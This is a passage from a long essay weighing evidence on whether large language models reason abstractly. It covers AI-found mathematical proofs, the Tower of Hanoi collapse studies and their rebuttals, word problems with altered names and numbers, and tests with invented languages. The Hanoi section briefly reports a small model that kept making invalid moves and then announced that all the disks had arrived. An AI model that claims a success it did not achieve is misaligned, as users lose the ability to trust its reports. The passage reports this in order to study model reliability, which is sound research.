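Erdős used more and more primes in a fixed number system, while the model fixed the primes and used larger and larger number systems. Sawin explains that people were unlikely to make this switch because choosing any one larger system and then proceeding as Erdős did gives exactly his bound again, so nothing suggests that the choice of system matters. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size. He had also thought of using growing ones, but found them "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

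Coding theorists had used such towers of fields for decades, and Alon and colleagues trace a key counting step in the proof to earlier work by number theorists. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the same group of experts would have found the counterexample if somebody had brought them together and asked them to look for one. Timothy Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it, and he suspects the series for this proof would be fairly short. The first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and a later one to try fields of increasing size while keeping the primes small.

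Neither remark means that the proof was merely recalled. A model can retrieve the theorem about towers and Erdős's grid, but nobody had written down how to combine them, and the combination works only if several quantities are controlled at once. This is close to the fourth test of an abstract representation, which is combining what one knows in a new case.

It is unusually clear what the model did and what people did. OpenAI (2026) attributes the proof to a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or equipped to search through proof strategies. OpenAI's staff chose a collection of Erdős problems and ran the model on it. The model generated the mathematics in one go, people then improved the exposition with the help of another OpenAI model, and outside mathematicians checked and simplified the argument. No one used a formal proof checker such as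 Lean. When Quanta Magazine asked about this, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck replied that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean".

### From counterexamples to general proofs

Gowers first misheard the news and thought the model had *proved* Erdős's conjecture, and he spent an evening adjusting his view of the world. He was relieved the next morning to learn that the model had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer doing that by trying many things and getting lucky. A proof that covers every possible arrangement of points would have needed a major new idea.

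By the end of November, AI systems had produced proofs of that general kind. One concerns the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal of $n$ samples into its frequencies. The standard method takes about $n \log n$ steps. In October OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that need very slightly fewer, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). On 24 November the company settled the question for linear circuits, the standard setting for the problem, by proving that about $n\sqrt{\log n}$ operations are enough and that no linear circuit can compute the transform with fewer. Timing many candidates can turn up a faster algorithm, but it cannot prove the second part, which covers every possible linear circuit.

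Andreas Maier reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal* (2026) that this result has a machine-checked proof in Lean. Lean is a programming language for mathematics whose small core program, the kernel, checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules. A Lean check establishes the theorem regardless of who or what found the proof, so it can't show how OpenAI's staff and the model divided the work.

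The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. It states that all the zeros except some well-understood "trivial" ones lie on a single line. Anthropic reported in August that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the known minimum proportion of zeros on the line from 41.6 per cent to 67.2 per cent. In October, AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Human experts have worked through that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

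On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of who did what. Alpöge came up with the plan to combine two ideas from a simpler "toy" problem and guided the work to the right setting for it. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me".

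Alpöge gives one example. Mathematicians had long known how to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems, using polynomials that vanish to high multiplicity, as $x^5$ does at zero. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart of multiplicity. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Claude suggested imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to $X$, the chain would have about $\sqrt{X}$ links. Alpöge expected this to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He works for the company that makes Claude, and the division of credit rests on his word, but a mathematician has little reason to give away credit for the best idea in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

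Formal checking was indispensable to this proof, which consists of 17 million lines of Lean. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists 175,187 modules, all of which compile. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies that the theorem is exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Nobody could write 17 million lines of correct Lean without compiling them along the way, so Lean's error messages almost certainly helped correct many mistakes too. According to Maier, nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the proof from end to end. A draft in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages.

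Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, lists other results from the same six months, including 706 that OpenAI released at once in October. In September, OpenAI settled the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. That case is hard to use as evidence of what a model can do alone because rumours about the proof's origin were already circulating among mathematicians, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. OpenAI denied the allegations.

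### Goertzel's forecast

The unit distance proof alone is hard to reconcile with Goertzel's 2023 forecast that transformers would stay below the level of PhD research. Gowers writes that if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation.

The forecast could still be right if the new models were not really variations on transformers. Companies keep secret how their best models work, so outsiders can't rule out a radical change. But OpenAI calls its model a general-purpose reasoning model, and ChatGPT was already trained partly by reinforcement learning in 2023, when Goertzel was writing about it.

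In that paper, he also described current LLMs as "closed-scope" systems. He thought their scope was wider than any one person's knowledge but still limited to tasks that people have already demonstrated on the internet. The unit distance proof fits this description if the task is "apply algebraic number theory to a construction", which people have demonstrated many times, but not if the task is "find out that Erdős was wrong". The description needs a rule for deciding when two tasks count as the same, because otherwise it can be made to fit any success after the fact.

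Choosing problems well is a real ability, but it isn't the multi-step reasoning that Goertzel said would stay out of reach, so he couldn't defend that claim by appealing to a broader idea of research. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, points out that human mathematicians pick a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply, whereas the best autonomous AI results have come from working through long lists of other people's problems. Gowers agrees that mathematicians do more than solve problems, though he expects AI to become good at building theories and asking questions too.

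### Does the checker do the reasoning?

A defender of Goertzel could make a better reply, that the LLM may only produce plausible-looking steps while another part of the system rejects the bad ones. The whole system would then reason, although the LLM would not. Computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that one straightforward reason the best systems work is that ordinary software guides and verifies the model's output.

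In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an LLM proposes changes to computer programs, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the best programs go back to the LLM for further changes. Mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution in 23 cases, equalled it in 36 and fell short in eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). An LLM that had learned only a patchwork of rules, each working in a narrow range of cases, might achieve these results given enough tries and a reliable score.

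The reply only partly accounts for the Riemann proof. Lean can reject an invalid step, but it accepts any valid one, including the endlessly many that lead nowhere. It can't generate the idea that a chain of theta lifts might stand in for multiplicity. The checker explains why 17 million lines contain no errors, but not how Alpöge and Claude found a route worth checking. The same is true of the Lean proof about the Fourier transform.

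The reply fails for the May proof, which the model wrote without a checker, and apparently for the olympiad medals. The olympiad models reportedly used no symbolic tools while solving the problems, although verifiers may have played a part in their training, as The Decoder's *AI Math Olympiad wins revive the debate over symbols* notes. Kambhampati emphasizes training. Developers can reward a model for correct proofs because a proof is either right or wrong, and he thinks the model then learns to combine steps that look like those it has seen. That may be how the ability arose, but it doesn't explain what the ability consists of. A model trained with a verifier can still solve problems without one.

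People can also do the filtering. Wood warns that the May result doesn't show all the times AI has offered a false proof. Even a model whose errors compound as Goertzel described would occasionally produce a sound long proof, so a company that tries many problems and publishes only the successes could make an unreliable model look reliable. This is a good reason to want success rates, and it weakens any conclusion about how consistently the May model reasons. Selection does much less to explain the proof itself, because an attempt must contain the right idea to be selected.

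OpenAI released an abridged and rewritten version of the model's chain of thought. Arul Shankar, who studied the chain of thought, found that the model quickly tried a wide range of ideas, mostly in search of a counterexample, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial idea. These written steps may not be what produced the answer, but their order looks more like a search guided by some understanding of the problem than like one long retrieval.

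Goertzel's reservations hold up better outside mathematics. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. Relying on first attempts is the opposite of what Shankar saw in May. Training may have taught models to persist mainly where mistakes are easy to see. A failed proof usually goes wrong at a definite step, but a mediocre research report has no such step. Abilities that depend this much on the domain fit Goertzel's patchwork, even if some of the patches are now larger than expected.

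The failed proofs of early 2025 support the evidential claim, but that claim has less force against a new proof that experts or a checker have found correct. For mathematics, the successes count heavily against the factual claim and the recall account. They also refute the forecast that Goertzel attached to the architectural claim. He counted a system that an LLM runs with help from other tools as an LLM system, so he can't credit the successes to Lean. The successes favour the abstraction account over local rules, because narrow habits would have to be remarkably well coordinated to produce the unit distance proof. However, nobody has published a study of the activations behind that proof.

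## Tower of Hanoi: the experiment behind "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, a month before the olympiad medals, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that reasoning models broke down on the Tower of Hanoi, an old puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, once the stack reached about eight disks. The six Apple researchers distrusted mathematics tests because the problems may appear in training text. Models had scored lower on the 2025 edition of one American contest than on the 2024 edition, for example, although human contestants scored higher. The researchers used puzzles instead because software can generate them at any size and check every move. In November 2025 they revised the paper to answer critics and dropped some of the tests those critics had objected to.

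### Four puzzles of adjustable size

In the Tower of Hanoi, $n$ disks of different sizes sit on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move them all to the third peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers start in a row on opposite sides of an empty square, and have to swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, $n$ actors and their $n$ agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver restacks lettered blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack. Adding pieces makes each puzzle harder without changing its rules.

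The experiment mainly compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, with their ordinary counterparts, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking. OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1 took some of the tests. Each model tried each puzzle size 25 times, with up to 64,000 tokens and no tools. A single illegal move failed the whole attempt.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. Claude in thinking mode was nearly perfect with five disks and almost always failed with eight. R1 solved 18 per cent of its eight-disk puzzles and none with nine.

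The chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles grew, but became shorter again close to the size where a model began to fail, even though most were well below the token limit. This pattern was clearest in o3-mini. In small puzzles, Claude often wrote a correct solution early and then kept going. With two disks, which take three moves, it found the solution at once and then went through it six more times. In large puzzles, Claude never wrote a correct solution and often stuck to an early wrong one.

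The researchers were most surprised by a further test, in which they put the solution procedure into the prompt. Carrying out a procedure should take much less computation than inventing one, yet the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes in both Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Hanoi is the better test of whether a model can carry out a procedure, because its instructions specify every move. A solver following the Checker Jumping instructions has to try every possible move and back up from dead ends, so it still has to search.

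### How a small error rate becomes a collapse

To move $n$ disks, move the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, move the largest disk, then move the $n-1$ back on top of it. If $M_n$ is the number of moves, then $M_n = 2M_{n-1} + 1$, which gives

$$M_n = 2^n - 1.$$

Three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023. Now suppose a system has this rule and makes each move correctly with probability $p$. If errors are independent, as in Goertzel's compounding-error argument, its chance of solving the whole puzzle is

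$$S_n = p^{\,2^n-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad S_{n+1} = p\,S_n^2.$$

Each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success. Squaring hardly changes a number close to 1, but it quickly shrinks a smaller one.

| Disks | Moves | Success at $p = 0.99$ | Success at $p = 0.999$ | Success at $p = 0.9999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
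| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.01% | 2% | 66% |

A system with a 0.999 chance of getting each move right solves most nine-disk puzzles but almost no twelve-disk ones, although it has the same rule and the same accuracy per move in both cases. A sharp collapse is therefore not evidence that the system lacks the rule. Compounding errors may also explain why the instructions didn't help, since a system that already has the rule gains nothing from reading it.

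The formula doesn't fit the scores, though. If a model solves 95 per cent of five-disk puzzles, it should solve about 66 per cent of eight-disk puzzles, but Claude solved almost none. The error rate per move must have risen as the puzzles got longer.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation of how that could happen. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 a ten-disk puzzle, numbered the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would be useless, and supplied a rule that identifies the disk to move at each step. Accuracy still collapsed as they asked for more moves. Their idea is that attention is slightly imprecise, and that its small errors add up over a long text until they tip the output into a wrong token. Accuracy then depends on the length $c$ and on two fitted numbers, a noise rate $r$ and the number of directions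 $q$ in which the output can go wrong. For $q = 2$ their formula reduces to

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

A system that follows this curve and succeeds in half of its 100-move attempts will succeed in 99.9 per cent of 31-move attempts and about 10 per cent of 255-move attempts. With independent errors, those figures would be 81 and 17 per cent. This curve stays flat for longer and then drops faster than the one for independent errors, which is much closer to what the Apple team saw.

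The formula fitted seven of the eight tasks that Raju and Netrapalli tried. The exception was ordinary addition, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes followed no smooth curve. They suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, and the curve did fit when they made it follow one prescribed method. A model that changes its method with the length of the number looks more like Goertzel's patchwork than a system with one rule and some noise.

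Some of the Apple findings have little to do with long sequences. River Crossing with three pairs takes only 11 moves, and Claude typically broke a rule by the fourth. In one attempt with two pairs, it rejected several legal moves as violations in its chain of thought, then missed a real violation and called the solution perfect. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models' training data included few examples. Compounding doesn't explain the shrinking chains of thought either.

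"The Illusion of Thinking" also emphasizes that Claude sometimes made an error before move 50 with twelve disks but got past move 100 with ten. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if errors occur at random and the first one comes at move 100 on average, about 40 per cent of attempts will still fail within the first 50 moves.

### Output limits, impossible crossings and programs

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply, appeared on 10 June. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. The first objection is that the models ran out of tokens. At ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before that, but argues that they stopped listing moves before they reached the limit. In someone else's replication, one model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

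Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models made illegal moves long before they could have run out of room, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within about the first hundred moves with ten. A model that only stopped early would leave a correct but unfinished list of moves. Lawsen's point may help explain why the chains of thought got shorter, but it can't explain the illegal moves. The team also tested whether random token selection caused the failures by making R1 always choose the most probable token. R1 then failed slightly earlier, at eight disks instead of nine.

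The objection about River Crossing was correct. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and the original study had counted those cases as failures. The revised paper leaves them out and cites the failures at three pairs. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then tried Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable versions only. With a boat for four, it reliably moved 100 pairs across, which takes nearly 200 crossings. This version is easy because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over a pair at a time, so nobody ever leaves their agent. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences work. A puzzle with a short solution can therefore be harder for a model than one with a long solution.

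Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the Apple study, for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, instead of a list of its 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and compare the request to a student asking to use software in an exam on integration. They are right that the program proves little, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses. It shows that a model can state the rule, but not that it can apply it. Goertzel noticed this gap in 2023, when ChatGPT correctly described how to solve an equation and then got the example wrong.

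A model's text can be convincing even when its moves are wrong. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes an attempt by Qwen3-4B, a small model, to solve the puzzle with seven disks, which takes at least 127 moves. The model played correctly up to move 22, then made an invalid move by putting disk 5 on top of disk 3. It continued with invalid moves for another 40 steps and, at move 63, the minimum for six disks, announced that all the disks had arrived.

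### One move at a time

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 the position after every move, which should help if the models know the rule and merely lose track of the disks. Both failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote out the whole solution at once, and they kept returning to earlier positions and repeating the same moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time from the current position, and it still failed on puzzles with about eight or more disks.

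These results suggest that poor bookkeeping wasn't the only problem. But Su and colleagues ran each test only once and didn't use reasoning models for this part. Also, a player who leaves the standard sequence can't get back to it by following the standard pattern alone, so an early mistake makes the rest of the puzzle harder.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took the same idea further and solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model. Each call asked for one move, and the prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, but no earlier history. The software discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and repeated the call until one answer had come up three more times than any other.

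If the model gets a move right with probability $p$ and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right one wins a race to a lead of $k$ votes with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.999$ and $k = 3$, the chance of a wrong decision is about one in a billion per move, and the million-move solution succeeds about 99.9 per cent of the time. Without voting, the chance of success would be around $10^{-456}$. Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate for a single move hardly changed as they added disks. The model could apply the stated strategy to a very large number of positions, and it did so more reliably without hundreds of earlier moves in its context. It didn't have to find the strategy or decide how to divide the work.

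The same method does much worse on Checker Jumping. Pushkin and Abbé (*LEAD*, 2026) gave models the best strategy and tested them one move at a time. In Hanoi, errors were rare and spread evenly over the moves. In Checker Jumping, models got most moves right almost every time but a few wrong more than half the time, and the difficult moves varied by model. Voting can't correct an error that appears in most of the votes. With voting, GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting solved every puzzle with 14 checkers a side and 96 per cent of those with 16, but none with 15 or 17.

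Neither random noise nor a single rule that worked for every size would produce that pattern. But GPT-5.2 could often fill the gaps when it followed the consequences of moves instead of seeing one position in isolation. When Pushkin and Abbé had the models work out eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed, GPT-5.2 solved all the puzzles with 15 a side and 80 per cent of those with 17.

### Longer tasks and newer models

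*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested execution without any planning. It gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then gave them one word at a time and had them keep a running total of the words' numbers. Without a chain of thought, Qwen3-32B almost always got the first step right, but fewer than half of its runs were still error-free after 15 steps.

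Part of the reason was that earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the earlier conversation, models got the next step wrong more often, and larger models were no less affected. Training on next-token prediction may cause this, because text with many errors usually goes on to contain more. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking switched on.

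Reasoning models could also handle far longer lists in one go. At 80 per cent accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. GPT-5's result implies about 99.99 per cent accuracy per step, and a model with that accuracy would solve ten-disk Hanoi nine times in ten. Adding numbers involves no rules about legal moves, so the rate doesn't carry over directly to Hanoi, but the result shows how far execution can improve without a new component.

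Models seem to have more trouble keeping their place than carrying out individual steps. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models wrote down a counter and read it back at every step. The paper reports that inserting blocks of text disrupted the counter far more than the work within each step.

Results for later models are mixed. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro succeeded at block-stacking problems, apparently by using its chain of thought as working memory while clearing one stack after another. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles, attributes the collapse in Hanoi to local errors that compound. Longer sequences still lower the scores of late-2026 models, at least in a very different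 task. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes in which each event has to set off the next. With 13 steps, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (working through the coding agent Claude Code) scored about a fifth of what they scored on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra's score fell least when it worked through OpenAI's own coding agent.

### Having a rule and carrying it out

Critics of LLMs welcomed the Apple results. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus said they confirmed his argument since 1998 that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and break down outside it. He called it embarrassing that LLMs couldn't reliably solve a puzzle that Herbert Simon had solved with AI in 1957. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the study's two lead authors, told Marcus that the models' failure to benefit from the algorithm showed that "their process is not logical and intelligent".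 In a more measured comment to Marcus, Kambhampati said he thinks LLMs learn to approximate the way an algorithm unfolds over longer and longer stretches, but don't reliably learn any single underlying algorithm.

Marcus acknowledges that many people also get eight disks wrong. He replies that people fail because they lack memory, while a machine has gigabytes of it, and that we build computers to be more reliable than we are. Those gigabytes mostly hold the model's fixed weights, so it has to keep track of the disks using its activations and what it has written so far. His point about reliability is a good reason not to trust an unaided LLM with a long and delicate procedure, but it is irrelevant to whether the LLM represents the rule.

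Sinha and colleagues take the opposite view, that the models in the Apple study had the right plan, since they followed it for many moves, and failed only in carrying it out. That is plausible for Hanoi, but a model could also start correctly without a plan, because the opening moves of the standard solution are the ones most likely to have appeared in its training data.

A model that fails to execute a known procedure may still represent it, and the pattern of its errors can help show whether it does. In Hanoi, errors are rare and evenly spread when a model sees one position at a time, which suggests that it has a usable rule but executes it unreliably. In Checker Jumping, errors keep recurring at the same few positions, which suggests that the model's rule is incomplete.

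Even a perfect score on Tower of Hanoi would not show which rule the model uses. With an even number of disks, a solver can alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg to the right (and from the last peg back to the first) and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. A system could follow this procedure without representing that a tower of ten contains a tower of nine. Starting from a scrambled position would be a better test, because this procedure would no longer lead straight to the goal, while a method that uses the nested structure still would.

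The models that could write the program but not follow it support Goertzel's evidential claim, because their correct description of a procedure was poor evidence that they could use it. Hanoi supports the factual claim only weakly. Checker Jumping and River Crossing support it more strongly, and their results fit the local-rules account better than the abstraction account. The recall account does not easily explain the results with randomly numbered disks or the million correct moves. The evidence on the architectural claim is mixed. Outside software made a weak LLM reliable by dividing up the task and counting votes, but reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought greatly extended what LLMs could do without such software.

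## Altered sums, invented languages and human error

Shojaee and colleagues made their puzzles harder by making them longer. Another kind of test keeps a problem's structure and changes only surface details such as names and numbers. Someone who can work out the cost of six apples at 40 cents each can also work out the cost of seven pears at 30 cents each, but a system that has only stored the apple problem can't. As with the height puzzles, a fall in accuracy would suggest recall or misapplied local rules, while steady accuracy would be evidence against recall. The test is fair only if the new problem is no harder than the old one and readers would agree on its answer, and both conditions are harder to meet than they look.

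### Word problems with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a public collection of more than 8,000 school word problems that developers long used to measure how well LLMs reason about arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, with conditions to keep the answers sensible. They generated 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models on them.

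They also wrote versions with an extra sentence that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant sentence |
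|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names lowered accuracy less than changing the numbers. Adding the irrelevant sentence lowered it far more than either, and showing a model eight solved versions of the same question beforehand usually didn't help. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that LLMs can't reason logically and instead imitate steps from their training data. The kiwi mistake does look like the result of a local rule, roughly "if some of the items are smaller, subtract them". The models also tended to multiply whenever a question mentioned a discount, whatever the context. But GPT-4o's accuracy barely fell when only the names and numbers changed, which is hard to explain if it was recalling stored answers.

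### Were the drops real?

Some of the drops in the table's third column are small enough to be due to chance. A score of 85 out of 100 has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, so Phi-3-mini's fall to 80.7 per cent proves little by itself. Desi Ivanova and colleagues made this kind of criticism in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the score on the original questions as exact, although it is only an estimate from a sample. They now acknowledge that their results are not statistically significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but they don't think extensive statistical testing adds much to their main point.

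Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the comparison on 20 of the models. They took account of the fact that some questions are simply harder than others, in every version. If $p$ is the chance of a right answer, their statistical model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bV + u_q,$$

where $V$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and $u_q$ is the easiness of question $q$. The number $b$ then measures the effect of changing the surface. It differed significantly from zero in only eight of the 20 models.

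The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. When Długosz and colleagues added the size of the numbers to their equation, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models. A model that makes mistakes with larger numbers is weak at arithmetic, but it may still understand the problem. In five of the eight models, the effect also disappeared when the researchers changed the format of the worked examples in the prompt. These findings don't prove that any of the models were unaffected, because a test with 100 original questions can easily miss a drop of two or three points. But they do make the results with new names and numbers weak evidence for recall.

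Długosz and colleagues didn't test the irrelevant sentences, and the drops those sentences caused are far too large to be due to chance. However, the right answer is sometimes debatable. People rarely mention a detail for no reason, so a solver may suppose that the questioner wants the small kiwis left out. Other questions are unambiguous. In one, Liam is buying school supplies and the solver must work out what he should pay *now*, given that prices were 10 per cent lower last year. The answer is \$291. The model o1-preview took 10 per cent off every price and answered \$261.90, which is what he would have paid last year. The scores therefore combine real misreadings with reasonable guesses about what the questioner meant. The guesses probably account for a good part of the drop, at least in the stronger models.

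*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates some of the possible causes by comparing new distracting sentences, written by Claude Opus 4.7, with neutral filler. Filler without digits had no measurable effect. When models wrote out their reasoning, filler that contained a number lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, and a sentence that sounded relevant lowered it by about twice as much. School problems seldom include a number that the solver doesn't need, so "use every number" nearly always works, and it is the sort of rule that the local-rules account predicts.

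### Newer models on altered problems

Surface changes affect the best recent models much less. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, each at several strengths, to the 100 questions that Mirzadeh and colleagues used. The stronger models mostly handled changes to format and wording, but they did badly when a question had no proper answer, especially when it rested on an impossible premise. A model that calculates an answer anyway may lack a good representation of the situation, or it may have learned in training to answer every question.

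*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered competition problems much harder than those in GSM8K in 13 ways. GPT-5.4 lost only 3 per cent of its accuracy on average, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 per cent, and Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52 per cent. All the models handled substitutions of meaning, the change closest to new names, fairly well. But models with downloadable weights did much worse when the researchers distorted the syntax or encoded the text visually, and some, including Qwen3, fell to zero on certain tasks. Because Claude's closest rivals lost far less accuracy, its drop suggests a quirk in how it handles garbled input rather than a limit on LLMs in general. It also shows that high scores on ordinary problems don't guarantee robustness.

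### Languages that work against the training text

An altered school problem still resembles thousands of others. For *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) wanted tasks in which familiar text would hinder models, so they described fictional languages in plain English, without sample output, and asked models to use them. They were arguing against the strong version of the "stochastic parrot" view, that LLMs only reproduce superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur near each other.

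The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3. They ran Qwen3 both with and without a chain of thought. Llama 3 was a base model, meaning it had not been further trained to follow instructions. Each model produced 50 outputs for each set of rules.

One test gave models a list of letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw" and "jx". One version of the prompt asked for a story in a new language built from these pairs. Another version included the same list but asked for an ordinary English story. If models only repeated what they had just seen, the rare pairs would be about equally common in both stories. In GPT-4o's output, they made up a median of 57 per cent of all letter pairs in the new language, but only 0.2 per cent in the English story. OLMo and Qwen (with chain of thought on) showed similar gaps once the researchers had removed comments and other stray text. Llama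 hardly used the rare pairs in either story.

In a second test, models had to add an extra, irrelevant verb to every clause and mark it with the ending "-qw". Verbs that occur close together in English are usually related in meaning. When the instructions added that the extra verb must be *unrelated* to the first, the two verbs became less similar in every model's output, but the models also marked fewer verbs correctly.

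The hardest test was a language written in digits and punctuation. The digit 0 separates words, 3 is any pronoun, 7 is a father, 8 is a cat and 9 is the verb "to be". Adding 5 makes a pronoun or parent female and puts a verb in the past tense. Possession is 4 after a pronoun and 6 after other words, and an exclamation mark on the verb shows happiness. "Her mother's cat was happy" then becomes

$$\underbrace{354}_{\text{her}}\;0\;\underbrace{756}_{\text{mother's}}\;0\;\underbrace{8}_{\text{cat}}\;0\;\underbrace{95!}_{\text{was happy}}$$

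with a hyphen to end the sentence. The prompt spells out the digits as words, so a model can't succeed by copying characters. The researchers scored each answer by its overlap with the correct string, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. Qwen with its chain of thought had a median score of 0.65, and it sometimes got the whole translation exactly right. GPT-4o came second with 0.06, while OLMo and Llama scored 0.

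Zimmerman and colleagues argue that the correct outputs are so unlike ordinary text that surface statistics would make a model less likely to produce them, and that a model that does produce them must represent what the instructions mean. They also searched eight large collections of training text for phrases from the prompts and answers, and found only a few matches, all to one paraphrased rule and all in unrelated documents, such as a manual for embroidery software. They call the result an existence proof of abstraction, but do not claim that the models reason or understand as people do.

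### Could something simpler explain the rule-following?

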